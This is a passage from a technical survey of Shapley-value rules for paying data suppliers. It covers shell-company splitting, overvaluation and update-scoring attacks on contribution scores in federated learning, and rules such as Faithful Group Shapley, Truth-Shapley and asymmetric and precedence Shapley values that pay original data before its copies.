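Only the top row meets the condition. In that row, one of B's shells adds $16 if it arrives first, $4 if it arrives after A alone, $8 if it arrives after the other shell alone, and $2 if it arrives last. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is $8, so the two shells collect $16 and A's payment drops to $14.

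The gain depends on how much B's two batches overlap. On their own they are worth 24, which is 8 less than twice the value of one. Once A's data is in the model, they add 6, which is only 2 less than twice what one would add. Splitting raises B's pay by a sixth of the difference between these overlaps, (8 − 2)/6 = 1, the same sixth that appeared in the earlier formula for mergers. In general, if the shells hold a and b records and the only rival holds r, the gain is

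$$\frac{\Delta(0)-\Delta(r)}{6},\qquad \Delta(x)=\bar U(x+a)+\bar U(x+b)-\bar U(x)-\bar U(x+a+b).$$

With more rivals, the overlap increases the splitter's total credit when fewer than half of them are present and reduces it when more than half are. Under the prudence condition, the overlap shrinks as data accumulates, so the increases outweigh the reductions.

The bottom row shows that splitting can reduce a supplier's credit. Some tasks need a minimum amount of data before a model learns anything, and a shell that is too small to help on its own loses credit to its rival. The proposition also assumes that everyone's records come from the same source and applies only to averages, so a supplier with unusual data can't rely on it.

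With one rival, B profits only modestly from splitting. If the top curve continues smoothly between whole batches, B earns about $16.34 with three equal shells and $16.51 with four, and can never earn more than $17.02, a manipulation gain of 1.13. Splitting is more profitable when there are more rivals. In a simulated market with eight suppliers of 60 records each, Burnat and Davidson measured gains of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78 for two, three and four identities. These are well below the gains of 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 that the same numbers of identities would bring if every part were indispensable.

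Lee and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two groups of 100 artificial data points. The value function was the accuracy of a simple two-class classifier on 200 new points. One group stayed whole while the other divided its points evenly among two, three and then four shells. The undivided group's value fell as the number of shells grew, although nobody's data had changed. The task was easy because the centres of the two classes were six standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier makes about one mistake in 740, and 25 points are enough to train one nearly as good. The demonstration is therefore close to the game in which two owners hold the same data, where an owner with four identities collects 4/5 of the value.

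### Paying record by record

Their remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, makes every record a player and pays each supplier the sum of its records' Shapley values. Moving a record to a shell company changes who is paid for it but not the amount. Yokoo and colleagues used the same approach when they computed payments for skills instead of identities.

Lee and colleagues derive the rule from five axioms. Four are versions of Shapley's own, and the fifth, faithfulness, requires that a group's payment not depend on how the other records are divided into groups. Only one rule satisfies all five, and the proof has three steps:

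1. If every record forms its own group, the four familiar axioms leave only the ordinary Shapley value for each record.
2. Now put some records into one group S and leave the rest single. By faithfulness, the single records earn what they earned before. The payments must still add up to the full value, so S receives exactly the sum of its members' Shapley values.
3. Any other arrangement that contains S must pay S the same amount, again by faithfulness.

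Faithfulness requires only that a group's payment stay the same when other groups rearrange themselves. This still stops a supplier from profiting by splitting, because its rivals' payments can't change and the total is fixed. Paying each supplier the sum of its records' raw Banzhaf values would also remove any gain from regrouping, but those payments need not add up to the value produced.

Record-by-record payment favours large suppliers. Suppose that, on the curve that levels off gradually, A holds one batch and B holds three. The group Shapley value pays A $9 and B $21. If each batch counts as a player, each earns $7.50, so A gets $7.50 and B gets $22.50, the same amount B would have collected by setting up a company for each batch. Like the anonymity-proof Shapley value, record-by-record payment removes the reason to split by paying suppliers as if they had already split, at the small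 supplier's expense.

The payer must also define what counts as a record. Otherwise, a supplier could split each long document in two and double its number of players, which would recreate the shell-company problem at the level of records.

### Copying without a second account

The theorem covers a fixed collection of records, so it does not apply when a supplier adds copies. In the earlier case where A and B have two batches each, B could upload both of its batches twice. If the copies don't affect the model, the $30 is shared among six batches, and B's four together receive about $17.87, more than B could get from any number of shells without copying.

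Under the faithful rule, B can gain credit by copying its own rows under one verified name, because each extra row counts as an extra player. Under the group Shapley value, copies within a supplier's own dataset earn nothing because they don't make the dataset more valuable, so a copier needs a second account. A platform that adopts the faithful rule to stop shell companies therefore has to check for duplicates even if it knows exactly who its suppliers are.

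Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before computing the payments, which they call an ad hoc remedy. The interventional value function of Falconer and colleagues would also fit into Lee and colleagues' framework, but it isn't available for every kind of model. The raw Banzhaf value discourages suppliers from copying their own data when returns diminish, but it doesn't deter an infringer who has only other people's data and is paid as much for a copy as the owner is for the original. Lee and colleagues leave open how to prevent both copying and shell companies for general value functions. Burnat and Davidson propose grouping suspected copies and then applying faithful payments. The faithful rule also doesn't protect against suppliers who exaggerate what their data is worth, which is a separate problem for every rule built on Shapley averages.

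### The price of faithfulness

Even an estimate of one supplier's total requires many trained models. The method of Lee and colleagues begins with the supplier's share by volume and then corrects it. For a supplier with s₀ of the n records,

$$\mathrm{FGSV}=\frac{s_0}{n}\bigl[U(\text{all})-U(\emptyset)\bigr]+\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}T(s),$$

where U is the performance of a trained model and T(s) measures whether samples of s records do better when they contain more of the supplier's data.

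Computing each T(s) exactly would take a lot of computation, but most samples contain a similar mix of records. If a supplier holds 30% of the records, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 300 of them, and hardly ever 400. For large samples, the method therefore uses only the typical mix. It draws a sample with that mix, adds one of the supplier's records, and trains a model. Then it replaces that record with another supplier's and trains again. The average difference, multiplied by 0.3 × 0.7, is very nearly T(s). Both models use the same sample because the difference between two independent samples would outweigh the effect of one record. For small samples, where this approximation is less accurate, the method tries every possible mix.

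For a given accuracy, the number of models grows with n times a power of log n. Estimating each record's value and adding up the results takes roughly n² times a power of log n, because errors accumulate in the sum and each estimate has to be more precise. Doubling the data therefore roughly doubles the number of models instead of quadrupling it. The guarantee requires that removing one record from a set of s changes performance by at most a constant multiple of 1/s, along with a similar condition on pairs of records. Lee and colleagues prove the second condition for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, when the loss function is smooth enough.

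This still takes far more computation than the group Shapley value. With five suppliers and a million records in total, the group rule requires 32 models, while the faithful one requires at least on the order of a million. The Shapley value also gives small sets a lot of weight, but a language model trained on a dozen documents performs too poorly to evaluate usefully. The proposed fix is to pad small sets with uninformative records, such as examples with shuffled labels, until they reach a workable size.

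Lee and colleagues tested accuracy on artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 players, for which they could calculate exact Shapley values. They compared their method with seven others that estimate individual values and add them up, allowing each method 20,000 evaluations of the value function. Averaged over 30 runs, their method had the lowest error at all three sizes and was among the fastest.

Grouping can distort results even when nobody is cheating. Lee and colleagues also valued the records of diabetes patients after dividing them by sex, age, body-mass index and every combination of these. The group Shapley value ranked the young, the middle-aged and the old each as the most valuable age group in at least one division, while the faithful rule always ranked the young highest.

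### Shell companies in an image generator

Lee and colleagues also attacked the royalty scheme of Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logo images each from Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks. Then they split Google's and Sprite's sets into subgroups of 20 and 10 images each and recalculated the royalties. Both brands' shares rose substantially, and for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", each received more than Vodafone did. Royalties based on the faithful rule stayed stable.

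The comparison comes from a single experiment. Each sample took nearly 30 hours of fine-tuning and evaluation, so Lee and colleagues used only two samples per estimate. In theory, the faithful shares can't depend on the grouping, so their stability was expected and is less informative than how far a 20/10 split moved the original shares.

If the developer keeps part of the revenue, splitting can become unprofitable. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the developer's cut by adding it to the game as an indispensable player, without whom no set of owners has any value. On the curve that levels off gradually, the developer would keep $18 of the $30 and leave A and B $6 each. If B splits in two, its share of the royalties rises from 1/2 to 16/30, but the developer's cut also rises, to $18.83, so B ends up with about $5.96, slightly less than before. If the developer fixes its percentage in advance,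 B still gains by splitting.

The developer may have its own reasons to manipulate the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) studied payments based on TRAK and LoGra, two methods that estimate from a model's gradients which training texts influenced an output. They trained a small language model on 20 books, 15 of which earned their authors money, then trained it further on the paid books while making it unlearn the free ones. The authors' share of each dollar fell from $0.72 to $0.26 under TRAK and to $0.60 under LoGra, because both methods shifted credit towards the texts the model had learned less well. The model still wrote in the authors' styles, although its accuracy at predicting the next word of their books dropped from 0.68 to 0.48. TRAK and LoGra don't compute Shapley values, but a developer who trains the models behind a Shapley royalty has similar control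 over the value function.

Shapley-based royalties have nonetheless spread to other settings. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses a special case that takes little compute to credit the documents an AI search engine retrieves, so a publisher who spreads an article over two pages would become two players. *AME* (2026) extends the idea to the makers of an image generator's base model and to those who fine-tune it. For music, *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) concludes that current attribution is too noisy for royalties to track what each creator contributed. It compares royalties with fixed fees, which give an owner no reason to split if the payer agrees on the total in advance.

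### When there are thousands of owners

A shell company might seem pointless in a very large market, where each account earns next to nothing. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out how fast one owner's group Shapley value shrinks as the number of owners I grows:

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{H_{I-1}}{I},\qquad H_{I-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{I-1}.$$

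Here n_i is the number of records the owner holds and n̄ is the average across owners. The signal c_i is roughly how much the model improves when the mix of training data shifts towards the owner's. The last factor is about 0.28 with ten owners, 0.052 with a hundred and 0.0075 with a thousand, so a market ten times larger cuts the owner's pay by a factor of five to seven. The approximation assumes that the other owners are independent draws from one population and that performance depends smoothly on the mix of records, not on their number.

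Tamine and colleagues don't discuss splitting, but in the formula the product n_i c_i is a sum over the owner's records, so dividing the records among shells leaves the main term almost unchanged. Any profit has to come from the part the formula omits, which is of order 1/I. Some of that omitted part comes from the chance of arriving first and getting credit for everything the data can do alone, and k shells have k such chances. As a fraction of the owner's pay, the profit should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/log I, which is slow because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is only about 7.

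The exception is an owner whose data looks like everybody else's. Its signal is zero, so the main term disappears and only the omitted part is left. If all owners have the same mix of records, this is the identical-data game again, and an owner with k accounts in a large market earns nearly k times its honest share.

Owners with distinctive, useful data gain little from shells, but they can still profit by copying their data. In this model, uploading every record twice doubles n_i and therefore the main term, so the owner's pay nearly doubles whether they submit the copies under one name or two.

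## Misreporting data in federated learning

Paying people by Shapley value requires measuring what each combination of their data is worth. A payer who holds all the data can train the models and measure this itself. In federated learning, the data stays with its owners, so the payer has to ask them to do the training, and an owner can raise its pay by using the wrong data. Identity checks alone don't prevent this, because the owner doesn't need extra accounts to do it.

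### Valuing data that the server cannot see

Federated learning trains one model on data from several participants, called clients, who can't or won't share that data. A central server sends the current model to every client. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns the changes, called an update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends out the new model for another round. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, give the example of MELLODDY, in which competing pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models for drug discovery. According to *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), developers are now scaling the method up to train large models over networks of participants who don't trust one another.

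Suppose that each client's data consists of blocks, such as one block of patient records per hospital ward. After training the final model on all the blocks, the server measures how well a model would have done with fewer by repeating the training for every smaller set of blocks and testing each model. For each run, it tells the clients which of their blocks to use, but it receives only their updates, so it can't check that they complied. It discards these models after testing them, so a client can spoil one without harming the final model, which the client may want to use or sell.

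### The overvaluation attack

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, worked out how a client can exploit these runs. Its total Shapley value is a weighted sum of the test results. Let there be n blocks, of which client i holds m_i, and let S be a set of s blocks that includes s_i of the client's. Unless S is empty or contains every block, its test result v(S) enters the client's total with the weight

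$$\beta_i(S)=\bigl(n\,s_i-m_i\,s\bigr)\,\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

Marginal contributions are differences between results, so a higher v(S) raises the credit of the blocks in S and lowers the credit of the blocks outside it. The weight of v(S) in a client's total credit is positive when the client's share of the blocks in S is larger than its share of all blocks. A client that wants more credit should improve the models in which it is over-represented and spoil those in which it is under-represented.

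For example, suppose client A holds two blocks of data, client B holds one, and a model's value is the number of useful blocks it was trained on, divided by 3. When the server asks A to train on one block without B, A trains on both of its blocks. When the server asks A to train on one block and B to train on its own, A trains on a useless block instead.

| Blocks in the run | Weight in A's pay | Honest result | Result when A misreports |
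|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | +1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A's second | +1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both of A's | +1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B's | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A's first and B's | −1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A's second and B's | −1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | +2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A's pay** | | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| **B's pay** | | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The manipulation gain is 4/3, and B loses two thirds of its pay although the final model is as good as before. If A can degrade the joint runs further, so that models trained on one of its blocks and B's block score 0 instead of 1/3, A collects the whole payment and B gets nothing.

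The attack also works on other rules, such as leave-one-out, which compares the full model with a model that lacks one block. When the server drops one of A's blocks, A can replace the other with a useless one, which doubles each block's score. A's total rises from 2/3 to 4/3, while B's score stays at 1/3. If the payer rescales the scores to a fixed budget, A's share rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

In a client's raw Banzhaf total, each run has weight (2s_i − m_i)/2^(n−1). For a client with two blocks, every run that uses just one of them has a weight of zero, so A would gain nothing in the example. This reflects Lehrer's 2-efficiency, by which the Banzhaf value gives two blocks the same total whether they are separate or merged. The protection fails once a client has three blocks, however. If A held three useful blocks and B one, each adding 1/4, A could raise its raw Banzhaf total from 3/4 to 9/8,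 which is more than the whole model is worth.

### The attack in practice

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks, including predicting apartment rents and sorting images and news articles. They divided 8,000 training examples into 9 to 11 blocks, gave these to three clients and picked one client at random as the attacker. The attacker flipped the features of its data to make a model worse and usually trained on all its data to make one better.

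The experiments also varied what clients send to the server, which can be a trained model, a numerical summary of each training example, or predictions on a shared public dataset. If clients send one summary per example, a client that trains on all its data at once would send too many. In that version, the attacker instead shuffled all its data into new blocks of the original sizes, each containing a mixture of the whole.

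The table shows the average change over the 21 combinations of task and method. Each percentage is the change divided by the average of the scores before and after, so the attacker's +77% under the Shapley value means its score slightly more than doubled. Beta Shapley is a semivalue that here gives most of its weight to small sets.

| Rule | Attacker's score | Total of the other clients |
|---|---|---|
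| Shapley value, by block | +77% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Banzhaf value | +51% | −71% |

The attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 48% to 120% in every combination. When the server kept only data blocks with above-average Shapley values for its next model, the attack lowered that model's performance by 8% on average and by 39% in the worst case.

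Zheng and colleagues argue that hiding the composition of each run, so that A doesn't know whether B is taking part, isn't a sufficient defence, because the server still has to tell A which of its own blocks to use, and A can work out the average weight of the runs that fit the request. Their argument clearly holds for the Banzhaf value, whose weight depends only on how many of its own blocks the client has to use.

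Hiding from clients which run they are in is more effective under the Shapley value. If the server asks A for one block, the model's score has a weight of +1/6 in A's credit if A is alone and −1/6 if B is also taking part. When both cases are equally likely, the average weight is zero and A can't tell whether to improve the model or spoil it. The weights cancel for any number of blocks, provided that the server trains on every set once and the client knows nothing about who else is taking part.

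But a client usually does know something about who else is training. If A trains alone, the average the server returns after the first round is A's own model, so A can tell it is alone and knows how to cheat from the second round on. Even without this clue, A can profit when returns diminish. Suppose the first useful block adds 1/2, the next 1/3 and the last 1/6. If A always trains on both of its blocks when asked for one, it improves the runs without B by 1/3 and the runs with B by only 1/6. The weights no longer cancel, and A's pay rises from 2/3 to 13/18, a manipulation gain of 1.08.

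### Counting only complete datasets

Zheng and colleagues then looked for rules under which clients do best by being honest. Their standard is Bayesian incentive compatibility, a term from auction theory. It requires that, whatever a client believes about the other clients' reports, using the requested data gives it the highest expected score and gives the others the lowest expected total. The second condition matters because payers often divide a fixed sum among the clients, so a client also gains when the others' scores fall.

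They consider linear rules, which include every semivalue, and write β_i(S) for the weight of a run in client i's score and β_{−i}(S) for its weight in the total of the others. Their theorem covers every run, short of the full one, in which client i takes part. A linear rule is incentive compatible exactly when

$$\begin{aligned}&\beta_i(S)\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \beta_{-i}(S)\le 0 &&\text{if } S \text{ contains all of } i\text{'s data},\\ &\beta_i(S)=\beta_{-i}(S)=0 &&\text{if } S \text{ contains only part of it.}\end{aligned}$$

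If a client uses only part of its data in a run, the result must not affect its pay. If it uses all its data, a better result must never lower its pay, which gives it a reason to train the best model it can. The paper concludes that if a rule also pays out the whole value, it can count only the runs in which every participating client uses its complete dataset.

The theorem assumes that each client believes the best data it could supply is its true and complete dataset. Zheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that a client with better data would have used it to train the final model too, since a better model earns more. The assumption fails for a client that also wants to damage the final model, a case they leave open. For example, a drug company might accept a smaller payment if its competitors end up with a worse model.

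Their own rule, Truth-Shapley, first gives each client its group Shapley value, treating the client's whole dataset as one player. It then divides that total among the client's data blocks. Let u_i(T) be the total client i would receive if it contributed only the blocks in T and the other clients contributed all their data. Each block's value is its Shapley value in the game u_i, whose players are client i's blocks.

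In the example, the server finds A's and B's totals from three runs: A with both blocks, B with its one, and all three together. A has nothing to misreport in these runs and receives 2/3. Dividing this between A's blocks requires runs with one block at a time, which A can falsify. If A trains on both blocks when asked for the first and on a useless block when asked for the second, the first block gets the entire 2/3 and the second gets nothing. This doesn't change A's pay, but it would mislead a server that uses the scores to decide which blocks to keep.

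Truth-Shapley distributes the whole value and is linear. Clients that add the same value to every group of other clients receive the same total, and a client that always adds exactly what its data is worth alone receives that amount. These two properties also hold among the blocks of one client. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other rule has all of these properties.

It doesn't guarantee equal treatment of blocks that belong to different clients. Like the group Shapley value, it can give a small client more credit per block than a large one. But it needs fewer training runs than the ordinary Shapley value. With three clients and three blocks each, it takes on the order of 2⁶ runs instead of 2⁹, or seven if the server only wants the clients' totals.

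The attack did not change Truth-Shapley scores in any of the 21 combinations, but the test's design guaranteed this, because the attacker misreports only in runs that affect its total, and under Truth-Shapley no run with partial data does. The tests without an attacker are more informative because they show whether the rule still identifies good data. Models trained on the blocks with above-median values scored 67.2 on average under both Truth-Shapley and the ordinary Shapley value. With above-average blocks, the average was 66.1 under Truth-Shapley and 67.5 under the ordinary Shapley value, though on handwritten digits Truth-Shapley was 6 to 14 points behind, depending on what the clients sent to the server.

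### Scoring the updates instead

Both rules still need a separate training run for every group of clients, which *Rewarding the Heroes* describes as intractable beyond about 20 clients. Many systems avoid the extra runs by scoring the updates that clients send during the real training. The federated Shapley value, for instance, takes one round's updates, averages every subset of them on the server and tests each average on held-out validation data. Each client sends only one update per round, so it can no longer behave differently in each run, but it can still design that update to score well.

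The earliest attack of this kind is *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which exploits the fact that many scoring methods reward updates that resemble the average. The attacker uses the last few models it received from the server to predict the next one, then sends an update that points towards the prediction. The attacker doesn't have to train on its own data, which may be poor. Xu and colleagues report that the attack worked against five scoring methods on three image datasets without reducing the final model's accuracy, and that six countermeasures were inadequate.

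They also prove that if the server measures resemblance by cosine similarity, the attacker can always raise its score by making its update larger, because a larger update pulls the average towards itself. For example, suppose the attacker's update has a weight of 1/10, is at right angles to the average of the others, and has the same length as that average. Its similarity to the overall average is 0.11, and multiplying the update by 10 raises this to 0.74. Limiting the size of updates would stop this trick, but not the prediction.

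*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the federated Shapley value itself. The attacker has few or no examples of some kinds of image, so it makes them with a pre-trained image generator. It adjusts the synthetic images until they push the model in roughly the same direction, and by a similar amount, as the previous round did. It then trains on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

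In each of nine tests with ten clients, the attacker was the client with the lowest score. After the attack, it ranked between second and seventh. In the attacker's best case, where a standard network was trained to recognise everyday objects, its share of the credit rose from 5% to 17%. The shares exaggerate the change because the researchers subtracted the lowest score before calculating them, so the attacker started near zero in most tests. The change in rank is a better guide. Attackers who already had high scores gained little. A common defence that removes unusual updates caught the attacker less often than random guessing would have.

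The final model's accuracy fell in six of the nine tests, by up to 4.4 points, and rose in three, by up to 7.1, although Gao and colleagues describe it as preserved. Where accuracy rose, the attacker may have earned part of its extra credit by supplying missing kinds of image. But its score rose just as reliably when the model got worse, which is a problem for whoever pays for contributions.

The same ambiguity appears in the tests by Pejo and colleagues. Their attacker knows the validation set and sees the other clients' updates before sending its own, so it can search for the update with the highest score. With five clients and census data spread evenly among them, this raised the attacker's approximate Shapley value by 76% to 160% in single rounds. The joint model also improved, and they suggest that the attacker therefore deserves its score. But the attacker has in effect trained on the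 validation set, so the improvement may not carry over to new data.

The second attack lowers a chosen rival's score. It works with as little as 1–3% of the validation set, but in every case the attacker's own score fell more than the rival's. Repeating the attack over several rounds also damages the model so badly that the server would notice.

Keeping the validation set secret would weaken both attacks. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* builds a payment rule on this idea, combining semivalues with a validation set that the data sources never see. Under the paper's conditions, submitting honest data is an equilibrium, so no source gains by cheating while the others are honest. The guarantee covers only Bayesian models, which express what they have learned as probabilities. The secret set also has to be clean, because *Validation-Induced Shapley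 Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that noise in the validation set alone pushes Shapley values towards zero.

Honest clients can also lose credit because of how the server combines updates. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients images whose labels were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random. Under plain averaging, a score based on cosine similarity ranked the clients in the right order, from 0.215 for clean labels to 0.173 for fully random ones. They then switched to Krum, a defence against malicious clients that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The client with clean labels now had the lowest score, 0.188, and the client with 75% random labels had the highest, 0.219.

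An approximate Shapley value hardly distinguished the clients under any method. With plain averaging, the clean client scored 0.203 and the client with random labels scored 0.189, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.03 in each score between repeated runs. In another test, a client with 51% of the data scored lowest of the five under plain averaging and highest under a method designed for uneven data, but that difference was also within the variation between runs.

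Some systems use secure aggregation, which protects privacy by letting the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that only the client itself can then calculate its leave-one-out score, which it reports to the server. The client can therefore report a higher score without having to predict models or generate images.

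### Splitting and misreporting at the same time

Truth-Shapley prevents misreporting by treating each client as one player, which leaves the method open to the shell-company attack. Suppose client A holds two data blocks, another client holds a third, and a model is worth 1 if it is trained on all three and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier games where every part is necessary, A can raise its credit from 1/2 to 2/3 by registering its two blocks under separate accounts.

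The faithful rule of Lee and colleagues removes this gain by giving each client the sum of its blocks' Shapley values, so A receives 2/3 whether it uses one account or two. A also has nothing to misreport in this game, because every incomplete set is worth zero. But in the earlier game, where each useful block adds 1/3, A manipulated this same rule to collect 8/9.

A client can also combine the two attacks. In the game where each block adds 1/3, opening a second account doesn't raise A's pay by itself. But the run with both of A's blocks and the run with only one then involve different groups of clients, and Truth-Shapley counts both runs. When the server asks A's first account to train without the second, A can secretly use both blocks, or a useless one, just as before. A again receives 8/9. The theorem no longer protects the payer, because the first account's block isn't the best data A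 could supply.

| Rule | All three needed: A has one account | Two accounts | Each block adds 1/3: A is honest | A misreports, one account | A misreports, two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Sum of block Shapley values | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Pay by number of blocks | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Truth-Shapley therefore needs clients whose identities the payer has checked, such as a few banks or hospitals that have signed a contract. Even then, a bank could give part of its data to a subsidiary that joins as a separate client. The sum of block values suits a payer who holds the data and can train every model itself, since no one else can then misreport.

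No rule that satisfies the familiar Shapley axioms can resist both attacks in federated learning. Lee and colleagues proved that the sum of block values is the only such rule under which a client's pay doesn't depend on how the others group their data. But that rule gives weight to runs in which a client uses only part of its data, like the 1/6 in A's case, and the theorem of Zheng and colleagues rules out any such weight.

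Paying by the number of blocks avoids this conflict by giving up the null-player axiom. It uses only the final model's result, so there are no other runs to falsify, and splitting blocks among accounts doesn't change the total payment. But it pays as much for a useless or copied block as for a good one. In federated learning, the server also can't count the blocks, so a client can raise its pay by claiming more than it has.

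## Paying originals before their copies

A payer who knows that B copied A's data has no reason to pay the two alike. The ordinary Shapley value pays them alike because it depends only on what each dataset adds, and a similarity penalty reduces A's pay along with B's. Several newer rules instead use the history of the data to count a copy only after its source. The copy then earns what it adds to data the payer already has, which is nothing for an exact copy. These rules still pay out the whole value, but they do not satisfy symmetry, and the payer must find out who copied whom.

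### Leaving out impossible orders

Suppose that in the X-ray example, B copied A's images and C collected its own. A copy can't exist before its original, so the payer drops the three orders in which B arrives before A. In the other three, A adds 6, 6 and 3; C adds 6, 6 and 9; and B adds nothing. Averaging over these orders gives A 5, C 7 and B 0. Game theorists call this the precedence Shapley value.

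It belongs to a family of rules that average marginal contributions over arrival orders, which need not be equally likely. Weber proved in 1988 that a rule belongs to this family exactly when it is efficient and linear, pays null players nothing, and gives no player a negative payment in games where adding players never reduces the value.

B earns nothing here, but its presence still lowers C's payment. Without B, A would receive 4.5 and C 7.5. If B is A's own second account, the owner's total rises to 5, as it did under the ordinary Shapley value, and the owner can declare the copy openly. The total rises because only the orders that place A before B remain, and A arrives early in a larger share of them. In the game where two owners hold the same data, an owner who declares k − 1 copies of its own still collects k/(k + 1).

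Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, trace this to a property that the precedence Shapley value lacks. The property is that a player's presence shouldn't change anyone else's share if the player adds nothing and no player who adds something depends on it. They propose a family of rules that has this property. These rules take the value that arises only when a group is complete and divide it according to the members' positions in the hierarchy. In the game with two owners, any such rule that treats unconnected players equally gives each owner 1/2, however many copies one of them declares.

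### Asymmetric Data Shapley

Another way to avoid the problem is to sort the contributions into groups and let the groups arrive one after another. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, were thinking of a packager, a firm that assembles other people's data and sells the resulting model. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a packager could claim half the value by duplicating the dataset. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, developed the idea into a rule for whole production pipelines. (Neither team is the one that studied overvaluation in federated learning.)

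The payer first sorts the contributions by their documented history. Original data goes into the first group, data made from it into the second, and so on. Contributions with no documented link between them and the same required sources share a group. If u belongs to group G, and U contains everything in the earlier groups, its payment is

$$\phi_u=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{u\}}\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(U\cup S\cup\{u\})-v(U\cup S)\bigr].$$

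This is the ordinary Shapley value of a smaller game that only the members of G play, starting with all the earlier data in place. In the X-ray example, A and C form the first group and B forms the second. A receives 4.5, C receives 7.5 and B receives nothing, as if B had never uploaded anything.

The rule keeps efficiency and linearity, but symmetry holds only within a group, and the null-player axiom counts a player's contributions only in the situations the pipeline allows. No other rule satisfies these four conditions for a given set of groups. Each group as a whole receives the value it adds to the groups before it.

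To estimate the payments, the payer uses the usual random sampling, but shuffles only the members of one group at a time and starts from a model trained on all the earlier groups. The exact calculation also takes less work, since twenty suppliers in two groups of ten require 2,047 sets instead of about a million. Zheng and colleagues also tried using stand-in models that take less computation for most of the sampled orders. On two datasets, this was no more accurate than the plain method for the same computing time.

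The grouping also avoids an assumption that the ordinary Shapley value requires. Suppose a dataset is worth 8, and a firm that checks its labels raises that to 10. To calculate the ordinary value, the payer must assume what the checking would be worth without any data. If the payer assumes zero, the firm receives 1 and the data supplier 9. The asymmetric rule doesn't need that figure and pays the firm 2 and the supplier 8.

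### What copies and improvements earn

Zheng and colleagues compared the two rules in 100 simulated markets, each with three original datasets. They added exact copies of all three, then copies of the copies. The models didn't improve, but the original suppliers' share under the ordinary Shapley value fell to one-half and then to one-third. The asymmetric rule paid both sets of copies nothing and left the originals' pay unchanged. Both results follow from the rules' definitions because the learning method ignores uniform duplication.

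They then replaced the copies with useful additions, either extra data for the rarer of two classes or data near the boundary between the classes, where a model makes most of its mistakes. Each addition improved the model on average, and the asymmetric rule credited it with that improvement. The ordinary Shapley value gave the extra data for the rarer class almost no credit and assigned most of its gain to the original data, so it can give too little credit to honest contributors as well as too much to copiers.

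A second test used handwritten digits. Two suppliers provided overlapping images, a service removed the duplicates, and someone then submitted an exact copy of the cleaned dataset. Of the total accuracy gain of 0.38, the ordinary value gave 0.14 to the copy and almost nothing to the service. The asymmetric rule gave 0.37 to the two suppliers and 0.01 to the service. The copy's ordinary value ranged from −0.08 to 0.14 across four reasonable methods of scoring combinations that the pipeline never produces.

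Zheng and colleagues also tested the scores for choosing data. In 100 markets for each of three datasets, they ranked derived examples by each rule, then added the highest-ranked or removed the lowest-ranked. The asymmetric ranking generally led to more accurate models than the ordinary Shapley ranking, leave-one-out or random choice.

### Adding weights for trust

Groups are a coarse way to describe history. If one supplier cleans another's data, the cleaned data has to wait for every original dataset in the market, including those it has nothing to do with. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, the team behind the faithful rule, instead let the payer draw a precedence graph, in which an arrow from one player to another means that the first must arrive earlier. The payer also gives each player i a weight λᵢ. A larger weight makes a player likely to arrive later,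 where the graph allows it, and suits data that the payer trusts less. The probability of an order π that respects the graph is

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k},$$

where M_t contains those of the first t players that no other player among them has to follow. At each place in the order, these are the candidates for that place, and they compete in proportion to their weights. The factor |M_t| ensures that equal weights make every permitted order equally likely, which gives the precedence Shapley value.

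To draw orders with these probabilities, a program starts with any permitted order and repeatedly picks two neighbours in the order as a possible swap. It never makes a swap that would violate the graph's constraints, and it makes the others with a probability that depends on the weights.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits with eight providers of 100 images each. One provider, the owner, had original images. A second rotated and blurred them, and four more trained image generators on the first two providers' data. A copier took half its images from the owner and half from the altered set, and a poisoner did the same but gave every image a wrong label. Each image was a player, and each provider received the sum of its images' values. In the last column, the weights are 32 for the altered images, 1,024 for the copier and the poisoner, and 1 for everyone else.

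| Provider | Ordinary Shapley | Graph, equal weights | Graph and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Altered images | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Four generators, total | 0.495 | 0.206 | 0.241 |
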